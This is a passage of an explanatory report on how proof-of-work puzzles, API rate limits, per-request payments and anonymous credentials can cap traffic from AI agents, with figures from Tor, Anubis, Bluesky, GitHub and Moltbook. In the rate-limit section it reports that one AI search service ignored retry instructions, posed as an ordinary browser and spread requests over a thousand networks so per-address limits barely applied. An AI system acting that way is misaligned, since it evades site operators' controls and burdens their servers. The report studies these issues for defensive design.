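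It is also unclear how much the puzzle adds, since a mail system with a filter that good could discard what it flags. The puzzle mainly slows down senders the filter has not yet judged. Gmail gets a similar effect without using electricity on puzzles, by making new domains increase their volume slowly. A CircleID column about Liu and Camp's proposal reports that Dwork herself had agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for email.

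### Memory-bound puzzles

Even without hijacked machines, computers differ enormously in speed. Laurie and Clayton give the example of a calculation that takes ten seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium and an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. A puzzle hard enough to bother a Pentium user would shut out a Palm Pilot user.

Memory speeds vary much less than processor speeds, and memory-bound puzzles take advantage of this. The computer has to look up entries in a table too large for the processor's own fast memory, and each entry determines where to look next, so a faster processor spends more time waiting. On one such puzzle, a 233 MHz television set-top box took only about four times as long as a 3.06 GHz workstation.

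Laurie and Clayton already assume a memory-bound puzzle when they calculate the factor of eight in their table, and the margin would be even smaller without one. Memory-bound puzzles narrow the gap in solving time between old and new computers, but they don't help against someone who controls a million ordinary computers.

### Tor: a puzzle that gets harder under load

The Tor network hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through a series of volunteers' computers. Its onion services are sites that hide their own location as well as their visitors'. To accept a visitor, an onion service must build a new path through the network, which takes far more work than requesting a connection. Attackers exploit this by flooding a service with requests, and the service can't block or rate-limit them by internet address because Tor hides their addresses.

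The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, introduced a proof-of-work defence in August 2023. Lee and colleagues call it the first deployment of such puzzles on a global scale. Tor Project's *Common protocol* sets out how it works:

1. The service publishes a random seed and a suggested effort, which is zero in quiet times.
2. The visitor's software solves a puzzle based on the seed and attaches the answer to its request.
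3. The service sorts waiting requests by effort and accepts the highest first, by default at an average of up to 250 a second.
4. Every five minutes, the service revises its suggestion. If it is dropping requests that followed its advice, or still has some waiting after a busy period, it raises the effort by one or to the total effort of queued requests divided by the number of requests handled, whichever is higher. If the queue is nearly empty, it cuts the effort by a third.

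This system combines a congestion price in computation with an auction. Visitors can offer more than the suggested effort, and their software raises its offer after each failed attempt, up to a maximum of 10,000. The suggested effort can jump in a single update but falls gradually, taking almost two hours to drop from 10,000 to zero.

Lee and colleagues tested the defence by attacking their own onion service on the live network for 24 hours. Without the puzzle, most legitimate visitors still had no connection after 90 seconds, when Tor Browser times out. With it, they waited only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so. The test used one service and one attacking machine with 30 cores. The Tor Project acknowledges in its *Proof Of Work (PoW) FAQ* that its own tests were small and that attacks that never happened are hard to count.

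Tor's puzzle requires a lot of memory and changes its internal logic with every seed, so special-purpose chips gain little. At the maximum effort, a fast desktop needs about 40 seconds and a phone from 2018 needs 115. Some processors can't run the compiled version of the puzzle and must use a slower one, which takes the same machines between 13 and 26 minutes, long after the browser has timed out. The Tor Project accepts that people with slow devices may be unable to connect during an attack. The same could happen without an attack, when a very popular story draws a crowd of genuine readers to a news site.

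To take every place in the queue at maximum effort, an attacker would have to solve 250 puzzles a second. At 40 seconds per puzzle, that takes 10,000 fast cores, which cost $500 an hour at cloud prices. Lee and colleagues put the cost at $478.90 an hour for a plain flood that drives up the difficulty and keeps it high. Hijacked machines are cheaper. Tor Project's *Motivation* estimates an upfront cost of $400 for a botnet of 500 computers and $36,000 for one of 100,000. The designers hope to stop the small botnet but say they would need other tools against the large one.

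Tor's designers and Laurie and Clayton disagree about how freely an attacker can use a botnet to solve puzzles. The Tor Project argues that hijacked machines are not free, because their controller could use them to mine cryptocurrency instead, and that owners notice when a fan runs constantly or a phone gets hot. Laurie and Clayton thought a program that solves puzzles only when the computer is otherwise idle could go unnoticed, whereas one that sends thousands of emails attracts complaints. Both could be right about different machines, since a loud fan is easier to notice on a laptop than on an office server in a locked room.

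Lee and colleagues also found a way to inflate the effort the service suggests. Just before a five-minute update, they sent a small burst of requests with hard puzzles, so that a few were still waiting when the service checked its queue. This registered as congestion, and the service raised its suggested effort from zero to 27,636. The whole attack cost about $1.20. A handful of requests with no puzzle was then enough to keep the effort high. On a fast desktop, the average wait rose above 30 seconds and about a tenth of connections timed out. On both a mid-range phone and an older, slower one, the average wait exceeded 90 seconds.

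Tor's developers acknowledged the problem, and Lee and colleagues proposed a different update rule. They found a trade-off that the new rule can balance but not remove. If the service raises the effort at the first sign of a queue, attackers can fake that sign. If it waits for stronger evidence, a real flood gets through for longer. Any congestion price that software sets from queue length has some version of this weakness, but exploiting it costs more money if attackers must pay for each fake request.

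### Anubis: a small puzzle for every visitor

The software developer Xe Iaso released Anubis in January 2025, after Amazon's web crawler had overloaded Iaso's own code server. A crawler downloads web pages in bulk, in this case for an AI company. Anubis intercepts requests to a website and sends a puzzle to any visitor that identifies itself as an ordinary browser. The browser has to find a number that makes a SHA-256 hash begin with 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 tries on average. Anubis then gives the browser a cookie, a small file that lets it back in for a week.

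Anubis therefore requires computation on entry rather than for each page, and the amount doesn't rise with load. A crawler that keeps its cookie can download a thousand pages after doing the computation once, but it has to repeat the work whenever it discards the cookie or changes its internet address to avoid blocks.

The desktop software project GNOME installed Anubis on its code-hosting site. Bart Piotrowski, one of its system administrators, reported in March 2025 that the site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours and that only 3% had passed the puzzle. The computation required probably wasn't what stopped the rest, because many crawlers don't run the JavaScript that solves the puzzle and would have failed at any difficulty.

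In August 2025, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated what it would cost a crawler to solve Anubis's puzzles. He counted about 11,500 websites using the software. A free cloud machine that computes two million hashes a second could gain a week's access to all of them in about six minutes, so the cost is effectively zero. That same month, the nonprofit code host Codeberg reported that AI crawlers could now solve the puzzles.

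The burden on people can be much heavier. Some phone users reported waits of up to two minutes in early 2025, probably because the puzzle was set to a harder level. Each additional zero required in base 16 multiplies the work by 16. Visitors who switch off JavaScript for security can't solve this puzzle.

### What a puzzle costs an agent

pavel (2023), in *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*, wrote on the Tor Project's blog that users gain access "by proving their humanity". The Tor Project's FAQ is more accurate and describes the puzzle as a way to verify effort, not users. An AI agent that works through a normal browser solves the puzzle just as a person's browser does.

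The comparison of puzzles below assumes that an agent spends one cent on inference for each message, as in the email example, and that a core-hour costs five cents.

| Puzzle | Time on one current core | Cost in cents | Added to a one-cent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anubis, 16 bits | 0.007 seconds | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| Hashcash, 20 bits | 0.1 seconds | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| Tor at maximum effort | 40 seconds | 0.06 | 6% |
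| Laurie and Clayton's harder puzzle | 346 seconds | 0.48 | 48% |

A principal who cares only about money lets the agent send a message when

$$qv > a + w$$

where $q$ is the chance of success, $v$ is the value of a success, $a$ is the inference cost and $w$ is the cost of the puzzle. The puzzle changes the decision only for messages whose expected profit before the puzzle, $qv - a$, is positive but no larger than $w$. With a 20-bit stamp, that means messages expected to earn less than 0.00015 cents each, and few agents will be operating on so thin a margin.

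For an agent that earns $50 per sale, the 346-second puzzle would move the break-even rate from one sale in 5,000 messages to about one in 3,400. If a small model writes each message for a hundredth of a cent, the puzzle makes each message 49 times as expensive and moves the break-even rate from one sale in 500,000 messages to about one in 10,000. Like postage, a very hard puzzle mainly deters cheap mass text, but this one would also have held up 13% of the British provider's customers.

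Proof of work costs a person more than an agent if the person has to wait for the computation to finish. Forty seconds of a person's time is worth about 22 cents at $20 an hour, roughly 400 times what the computation costs. An agent can work on something else in the meantime or run overnight. Email partly avoids this problem because the sender's computer can prepare the stamp while the sender does something else.

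### When the work is wasted

Unlike postage, which transfers money from the sender to someone else, proof of work uses up electricity and machine time without paying anyone. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems*, call this "resource burning", the verifiable consumption of resources purely to convey information. They doubt that anyone can eliminate this consumption, because the technique resembles costly signalling, where a signal is credible only because sending it uses up resources. Dwork and Naor had earlier hoped for a puzzle whose answer would be useful for something else.

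In the earlier example of sixty strangers writing to one person, a charge of four cents paid to the recipient raised the total benefit from 60 cents to 108. If the senders burn the four cents on computation instead, they still gain 108 cents and send 36 messages, but the recipient loses 144 cents' worth of attention and gets nothing in return. The total is a loss of 36 cents, worse than having no limit. Burning is worthwhile only if it drives away a lot of harmful traffic while legitimate users burn very little.

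Requiring a computational puzzle for every email would use a lot of electricity. Laurie and Clayton assume that a computer uses 120 watts, so solving 60 puzzles a day at 346 seconds each would take about 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Across the 260 million computers they counted, legitimate mail alone would use about 180 gigawatt-hours a day, and hijacked machines would still send spam.

Tor's defence comes much closer to passing. An onion service requires no work until its queue builds up, and a legitimate visitor usually needs only one or two connections, while a flood needs hundreds every second. Attackers who rent their computers pay for each connection, and when they give up on requests, the rest of the network has less work to do. A site that runs Anubis all day at the default setting requires very little work from each visitor, but it will stop only crawlers that can't or won't run the code.

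## API rate limits: how platforms meter automated accounts

A rate limit refuses a client's requests above a set number per second, minute or day. Unlike proof of work, it doesn't require the client to do a computation for each request. Agents often send their requests through an API (application programming interface), the set of commands that a service accepts from other programs. To apply a limit, the operator has to know which requests come from the same client. It usually identifies clients by account or, if they haven't logged in, by internet address.

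### The token bucket

One common method is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most $B$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens a second. A request uses up one token, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If the bucket held $n$ tokens after the last request, then $t$ seconds later it holds

$$\min(B,\; n + rt)$$

The server has to store only two numbers per account, the tokens left and the time of the last update.

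Suppose the bucket holds ten tokens and gains one every six seconds.

1. An agent that has sent nothing for a minute has a full bucket of ten.
2. It sends 14 requests at once. The server accepts ten and refuses four.
3. Six seconds later the bucket holds one token, so the agent can send one more request.
4. If the agent now waits for 30 seconds, it saves up five tokens for its next burst.

A fixed window is simpler. The server counts requests in each clock minute and resets the count when the next minute begins. If the limit is ten requests per minute, an agent can send ten just before 12:01 and ten more just after. A sliding window prevents this by counting the requests in the 60 seconds before each new one, but an exact version has to store the time of every recent request.

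| Method | Most requests in two seconds | Most requests in any 60 seconds | Most requests in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 20 | 20 | 14,400 |
| Sliding window | 10 | 10 | 14,400 |
| Token bucket | 10 | 20 | 14,410 |

The choice affects bursts but hardly changes the daily total. An operator who cares about the total needs a separate daily limit.

### Refusals and retries

A server can refuse excess requests with the HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and add a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait. GitHub, which hosts software projects, refuses them with 429 or 403. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* tells clients to wait for the time given in the header or, if there is no header, for at least a minute, then for exponentially longer periods if the refusals continue. Clients that keep sending requests while they are being refused risk a ban.

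Waiting matters because a refusal also takes work. Suppose a server can serve 100 requests a second, and refusing one takes a tenth as much work as serving one. If $N$ requests arrive each second, where $N$ is between 100 and 1,000, the server has time to serve

$$s = \frac{1000 - N}{9}$$

of them. At 550 arrivals a second it serves only 50, and at 1,000 it spends all its time on refusals. Clients that retry immediately therefore make the server less productive, which leads to more refusals and more retries.

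Giving every client the same delay only postpones the problem. If the server gives 1,000 clients a 60-second delay at noon, they all return at 12:01. Well-designed clients add a random amount to each wait. If this spreads the 1,000 retries evenly over 20 seconds, the server receives 50 a second.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) tested whether AI search services wait when a server tells them to. They asked the services questions about web pages on servers the researchers ran, and logged the resulting requests. Some requests received a 429 ("Too Many Requests") or 503 ("Service Unavailable") error with an instruction to wait ten seconds. None of the services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI waited ten seconds and then tried again. Anthropic's gave up, which relieves the server at least as much as waiting would. OpenAI's gave up after a 429 but retried too early after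 a 503. xAI's sent several overlapping requests, as it also does when the server returns no error.

### Bluesky and GitHub

The social network Bluesky allows each account 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Bluesky's *Rate Limits* lists how many points each action uses, which determines how many times an account can take that action in an hour or a day.

| Action | Points | Most per hour | Most per day |
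|---|---|---|---|
| Create a record (a post, like or follow) | 3 | 1,666 | 11,666 |
| Update a record | 2 | 2,500 | 17,500 |
| Delete a record | 1 | 5,000 | 35,000 |

A Bluesky account that posts at the full hourly rate uses up its daily budget in seven hours. Spread evenly over the day, the budget allows a post every 7.4 seconds, and an agent that writes 1,000 posts a day uses less than 9% of it. The limits are this high because Bluesky based them on its most active human users. It wrote in *Rate Limits, PDS Distribution v3, and More* that they should affect no human but should constrain bots, such as those that follow every user or like every post.

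Bluesky lets each IP address create up to 100 accounts every five minutes. Each address can also make 3,000 requests of any kind in five minutes, or 864,000 a day. If each request creates one record, 74 accounts posting at their daily maximum would use up the daily allowance, and one address can open that many accounts within five minutes. The limit on each address therefore restricts a person with many accounts more than the limit on each account does, but a person who can rent more addresses can get around both.

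Other organisations can run their own servers on the same network. Bluesky's relay, which collects activity from all the servers, accepts up to 10,000 events a day from a new one. That is fewer than the number of records a single account hosted by Bluesky may create in a day. Adding accounts to the new server does not raise the limit, but Bluesky will raise it on request as the server grows.

GitHub allows a logged-in user 5,000 API requests an hour and counts requests from the user's own scripts and most apps together, so five agents on one account share that limit. Apps owned by organisations that buy its Enterprise Cloud service can make 15,000 an hour, so GitHub already rations some of its capacity by price. GitHub also limits requests that create content, generally to 80 a minute and 500 an hour, and counts actions on the website towards these limits. An agent making 80 of these requests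 a minute would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes.

Companies that sell access to language models limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests, because long texts take more computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic sets separate limits for each organisation on requests per minute and on the amount of input and output text. OpenAI has six limits per organisation and model, and exceeding any of them returns a 429 error.

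### Limits that protect servers but not readers

A rate limit low enough to protect a server may still allow far more content than people can read or review. Reading one Bluesky account's daily maximum would take 32 hours at ten seconds a post. A software maintainer who spends ten minutes on each item would need 83 hours to review the 500 that one GitHub account can create in an hour.

Lowering the limit per sender helps only up to a point. A maintainer who works six hours a day can review 36 items from all senders, and a thousand strangers submitting one item each would exceed that without breaking any per-sender limit that still lets people contribute. Someone has to count the items each recipient receives, as GitHub projects can when they cap pull requests (proposed changes to their code). On Wikipedia, the editors who have to deal with bots' edits set the speed rules for bots.

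### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 with much stricter posting limits than Bluesky. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's software fetches an instruction file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it step by step, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. A modified copy of Moltbook's instructions, which the user zqm0779 published as *moltbook*, lists limits of one post every 30 minutes, 50 comments an hour and 100 requests a minute. An agent that posts too soon gets a 429 error with the number of minutes left to wait.

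Moltbook's limit of one post every 30 minutes allows 48 posts a day, compared with 11,666 on Bluesky. But anyone could register an agent with a single request, without logging in. A human owner was then supposed to confirm the agent by posting on X, and the instructions said each X account could have only one agent. The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, showed that the confirmation rule did little to limit the number of agents, because registration had no rate limit and a simple script could have created millions. The figure of 88 agents per human owner comes from this database.

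Moltbook's limit allowed each agent 48 posts a day, so an owner with 88 agents could publish 4,224, or about one every 20 seconds. All 1.5 million agents together could have published 72 million a day. Limiting each of the 17,000 owners to 48 posts would have reduced the maximum to 816,000, but Moltbook would have needed a reliable way to tell which accounts belonged to the same person.

Most of this allowance went unused. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 121,000 agents that posted during the first 40 days, and the busiest day had about 149,000 posts. Moltbook's homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only 184,909 active ones over a longer period. Moltbook's cap put no useful limit on what one person could do. The number of posts depended mainly on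 how many people kept their agents running.

A tighter cap per account would have done little to limit comments. On one day in early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments. At the limit of 50 an hour, about 1,830 agents could write that many in a day, and 21 average owners would have that many agents. ClawHub's *Moltbook Publisher*, a guide for agents, gives a limit 24 times tighter, 50 comments a day. At that rate the same volume would take 44,000 agents, which 500 average owners, or 3% of the owners, would have.

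Enforcement also seems to have been uneven. A limit of one post per 30 minutes allows 720 posts over 15 days in April and May. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the author at the 99th percentile made 714, which suggests the limit was restricting the busiest accounts. But one account made 6,384, almost nine times the limit. Moltbook may have exempted it, changed the rule or failed to apply it. Before Wiz's discovery, anyone could also avoid the API's limits by writing directly to the database.

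Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files with activity on the site. They found that hard constraints such as rate limits changed agents' behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in their checklist.

According to the instruction file, the post limit was meant to encourage quality over quantity, but there is little sign that it did. In data collected by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and 64.6% of comment-post pairs had no argumentative connection. Upvotes are a weak measure of quality when agents seldom vote, but the second figure doesn't depend on votes.

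### How limits set for human speed fare

Agents that write with a language model can post much faster than people but still far slower than the bots that platforms designed their limits for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where software can post jobs for people. The most active agent account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, a rate of about 130 an hour. That is very fast for someone writing job advertisements, but only a quarter of GitHub's hourly limit on new content and a thirteenth of Bluesky's.

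Stricter limits slow agents down. In *AIRTBench* (2025), language models tried to solve security challenges through an API with a rate limit. The share of attempts that hit the limit ranged from about 2% for one Llama model to 33% for GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most challenges despite hitting the limit in 16% of attempts. The Llama models rarely hit it and did worse, so frequent refusals don't explain why some agents did better than others. These models are much less capable than current ones, which can run for longer and in larger teams.

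Rate limits per internet address can restrict AI services that identify themselves more than those that don't. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request per question, named themselves and came from one or two cloud networks. xAI's sent a median of six requests, presented itself as an ordinary browser and used addresses in more than a thousand networks. A per-address limit therefore counts many OpenAI or Anthropic users together but barely affects xAI's service. GitHub allows clients that haven't logged in 60 requests an hour per address, so a fetcher with 1,000 addresses could make 60,000 an hour.

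A website that turns away traffic during a busy minute could also be missing from some AI answers for half a day, longer than its operator intended. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a page returned a 503 error once and then worked normally. Anthropic's service did not request the page again in the following 11 hours or so, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes.

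### Tiers instead of blocking

Many websites have responded to AI traffic by blocking it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes rate limits as the default instead, on the principle that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person. Someone can read a public page without logging in, so their agent should be able to as well, but neither may copy a million pages for resale.

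Under the proposal, each request carries headers that state the agent's identity, whom it represents, its purpose and its expected request rate. Anonymous agents on personal errands get free access with a rate limit. Agents with proof of a user's subscription get what the subscriber has paid for. Companies collecting training data negotiate a licence, and sites block only malicious behaviour. Each publisher chooses its own numbers. To stop impersonation, agent operators would sign their requests cryptographically, as DKIM signatures tie an email to a domain.

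A signature can prove which company sent a request, but not what the request is for. A company could label a training crawl as personal use, and a single request would look the same either way. A signature also doesn't show how many people are using an agent. If a site gives each declared user a separate allowance, an operator can invent users, which recreates the multiple-account problem. If the site gives the whole company one allowance, a service with a million customers will use it up immediately.

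Chen and colleagues suggest another header, which would mark a request as essential or exploratory so that an overloaded site could serve the essential ones first. Agents would have an incentive to mark every request as essential unless doing so used up more of their allowance or cost money.

### Paying for each request

HTTP has long reserved a status code for payment, 402 "Payment Required", but websites hardly used it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of global internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permits them. It also introduced pay per crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler for each request. To explain the demand for pay per crawl, Bandara and colleagues cite mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which has an interest in them because it sells the service. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, while Anthropic's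 crawler fetched 73,000 for each visitor Anthropic sent.

A charge per request works against a fetcher that spreads its traffic over a thousand networks, where a limit per address doesn't, because the fetcher must pay for every request and will only make those worth the price. The charge works less well as payment for content. Chen and colleagues found that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a fetched page to answer other customers, for about 30 minutes at OpenAI and a day or more at the other two. If 200 people ask one of these services about an article while it holds a copy, a publisher charging one cent per fetch earns one cent instead of two dollars. One cent is the right charge for server load, since the publisher's server did the work only once.

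The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released in May 2025, lets software pay without an account. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants data from a weather service:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request.
2. The server replies with a 402 and a price, such as 0.01 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar, so about one cent).
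3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and sends it with a new request.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the ledger's transaction fee.
5. The server sends the data.

The ledger is public, so researchers can measure uptake. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the main blockchain they studied, between September 2025 and June 2026. They also traced who controlled the paying and receiving wallets. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets.

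Only $187,861, about $670 a day, can be shown to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue from outside its own group. The figure for independent trade could be much higher, up to $20.3 million, because many recipients may be private services that the catalogue doesn't list. But the catalogue also suggests that demand is low. Its 25,163 listings on Base shared just 811 recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10.

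Facilitators pay the transaction fees, so someone who wants to make a service look busy can send money between their own wallets almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators could have produced the entire payment count for about $355,583 in fees, roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. Because payments cost senders so little, a system meant to put a price on requests drew a flood of payments.

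A seller could use x402 to charge a congestion price, since every 402 reply quotes a price and the server could raise it when it is busy. Few sellers appear to vary their prices. Of the 25,163 listings, 259 offered the protocol's dynamic-pricing option, and 185 of those came from one address that had never completed a transaction. The 11 addresses that advertised the option had earned at most $1,040.63 in total.

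## Anonymous credentials: one limit per person, however many agents

A site that allows 20 posts a day must decide which posts count toward the same limit. It could set the limit per agent, account, principal or agent operator (the company that runs agents for its customers). Suppose one person runs fifty agents, spread evenly over ten accounts, through an operator with 10,000 customers.

| The site counts | Most this person can post in a day |
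|---|---|
| Each agent | 1,000 |
| Each account | 200 |
| Each principal | 20 |
| Each agent operator | 20, shared with 9,999 other customers |

Limiting each agent achieves little, because a new agent is another copy of a program. Limiting each account works better only if accounts are hard to open, which they weren't on Moltbook. If the limit were 20 posts a day per operator, an operator with 10,000 customers could give each of them an average of one post every 500 days. If the site raised that operator's limit to 200,000, enough for 20 posts per customer, one customer could use thousands of them unless the operator had its own rules.

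Counting principals probably gives most sites the result they want, but a site then has to recognise when ten accounts belong to one person. It could ask everyone for a passport. Anonymous credentials avoid this because an issuer checks each person once, and cryptography stops anyone from connecting that check to what that person does later.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass dates from 2018, when its purpose was to spare Tor users from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, according to Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since standardised it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could limit AI agents:

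1. The user logs in to the agent operator, which confirms that this user is still within an allowance of, say, 100 tokens an hour.
2. The user's software picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature form one token.
4. The agent attaches a token to each request. The website checks the signature and makes sure it has not seen the number before.

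This example of the disguise uses arithmetic modulo 33, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it to recover the number. To get a signature on 4, the software picks a random number, 8, cubes it to get 17, and sends 4 × 17, which leaves 2. The issuer returns 2⁷, which leaves 29. The software then divides by 8 to get 16, since 8 × 16 also leaves 29. The signature is valid because 16³ leaves 4.

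The issuer has seen 2 and 29, while the website sees 4 and 16. A different number with a different random factor could also have produced the 2, so the issuer and the website can't match their records even if they share them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the secret power.

Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which help people with Apple devices get past CAPTCHAs. Mozilla lists Apple's Private Relay, Chrome's IP protection and the search engine Kagi as other uses. In several of these systems, a few parties agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them, which is much easier than getting the whole web to agree.

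Cloudflare identifies three problems with using these tokens for agents. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic when the issuer signs it, or 500 kilobytes per 1,000 requests. A user can't safely show the same token to two sites, because the sites could compare records and link the visits, so a limit of 100 requests at every site would require a separate batch of tokens for each site. A site that detects an attack can refuse one request but can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

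### Anonymous rate-limited credentials

An anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) replaces the batch of tokens with one credential that works a fixed number of times at each site. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, set out the design. After whatever check the issuer requires, it signs a secret number $k$ that it never sees. For each request, the user's software then calculates a tag,

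$$\text{tag} = \frac{1}{k+n}\,T$$

where $n$ counts the requests from 0 up to one less than the limit, and $T$ is a point on an elliptic curve derived from public information such as the site's name and the date. The software also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the credential is valid and $n$ is within the limit without revealing $k$, $n$ or which credential it is.

Suppose $k$ is 7, the limit is three requests a day and the arithmetic is modulo 101. One divided by 7 is 29, because 7 × 29 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. The three tags are then $29T$, $38T$ and $45T$. The site can't recover 29 from the point $29T$ with an ordinary computer, so the tags look unrelated. A fourth request has to reuse a value of $n$, which repeats a tag. The site refuses the request and learns that two requests came from the same credential, but not whose credential it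 is. The next day $T$ changes and the allowance starts again.

With a limit of 20, fifty agents that share a credential can together make 20 requests a day at each site. They can send these at the same time, but they need a common counter, because two agents that use the same $n$ will waste a request and reveal that they share a credential.

Quantum computers could undo this privacy. Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explains that a quantum attacker could recover the multipliers from stored tags. In the example, the attacker would turn 29, 38 and 45 back into 7, 8 and 9, and the consecutive numbers would reveal that all three tags came from one user. A site could save tags until quantum computers arrive, which Patton thought might happen as early as 2029.

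The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC in October 2025, on condition that cryptographers review it (IETF, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, 2025). The group stopped work on ARC in July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would stay private against quantum computers, according to the published history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). As a result, the scheme that most directly implements a volume cap per person has no standard in development.

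### Credit tokens

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) hold a balance instead of a count. Patton finds that a quantum attacker could forge new tokens but couldn't break their privacy. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), the user's software reveals a one-time number and the amount it wants to spend, and proves that the balance is large enough. The issuer cancels the one-time number and signs a new credential for the remaining balance without seeing that balance. To prove that the remainder isn't negative, the software shows that it can be written in a fixed number of binary digits, without revealing the digits. Twelve, for example, can be written as 1100, but a negative number can't be written this way.

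The user can't spend again until the new credential arrives, so if each request takes half a second, fifty agents sharing one credential can make at most 120 requests a minute in total. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, point out that a site can also end a session by refusing to return the remainder. This stops an attacker from using their unspent tokens.

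Platforms can also use credits to set a congestion price. Cloudflare suggests deducting credits according to the resources a request consumes, and deducting more for suspicious requests. Suppose everyone gets 100 credits a day, and a request uses one credit at quiet times and five at busy times. A principal can then make 100 requests at quiet times or 20 at busy times, so agents have a reason to wait for quiet hours. Since everyone starts with the same number of credits, rich users have no advantage unless people can buy and sell them.

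Anonymous credentials take little computation. This table shows total server times for 1,000 requests, calculated from Cloudflare's timings of an early version of ARC. A later version requires more computation per request.

| Scheme | Requests in parallel | Site can cancel unused allowance | Server time per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens (blind RSA) | Yes | No | 2.7 seconds |
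| ARC | Yes | No | 0.7 seconds |
| ACT | No | Yes | 1.8 seconds |

A bigger obstacle is that both ARC and ACT require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions without this restriction are possible but need more computing resources.

### The rate-limiting nullifier

ARC and ACT rely on a server that records which tags or one-time numbers it has received. On a peer-to-peer network, no single server receives every message, and refusing messages over the limit may not be enough, since every computer that checks them has to do some work. The rate-limiting nullifier, which the pseudonymous Ethereum researcher Barry WhiteHat proposed in 2019, adds a penalty that anyone can impose on a sender who exceeds the limit.

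Each member registers a secret number and pays a deposit. In each period, the member's software combines the secret $s$ with the period's number to get a slope $a$. Every message then reveals one point on the line

$$y = s + ax$$

where $x$ comes from hashing the message. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point really lies on a registered member's line, without showing whose.

If a member's secret is 42 and this period's slope is 5, a message with $x = 3$ reveals the point (3, 57). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't reveal the secret on its own. A second message in the same period, with $x = 8$, reveals (8, 82). Anyone who sees both points can calculate that the slope is (82 − 57) / (8 − 3) = 5 and the secret is 57 − 5 × 3 = 42. Whoever knows the secret can expel the member and claim the deposit. Points from different periods lie on different lines, so a member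 who keeps to the limit never reveals enough to solve for the secret. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, and later versions allow several messages per period by giving each message its own line.

Patton's slides describe a similar way to repair ARC. The user commits to a secret curve instead of a line, and the tags are points on it. With a limit of $N$, the first $N$ points reveal nothing, even to a quantum computer. But the work grows in proportion to $N$, and the limit applies across all sites rather than to each one.

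The messaging network Waku uses rate-limiting nullifiers against spam. Under this scheme, if two of the fifty agents share a membership and post in the same period, even by mistake, their principal loses the deposit, whereas ARC would only refuse the second post.

A deposit doesn't limit people to one membership, either. Suppose it is $10 and buys one message every ten minutes, or 144 a day. Fifty memberships tie up $500 and allow 7,200 messages a day. At 5% annual interest, the holder forgoes about seven cents a day, or about a thousandth of a cent per message, which is close to what Storm's spam earned per message. A network must either demand a much larger deposit, which would exclude poorer users, or check who is joining.

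### One credential per person

A personhood credential is meant to provide that check. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that an issuer give each person at most one credential. The holder must also appear under a different pseudonym at every service, so that services can't link their records to each other's or to the issuer's. People could also use the credential to show that an agent acts for a real person. The fifty agents would then share one person's limit of 20 posts.

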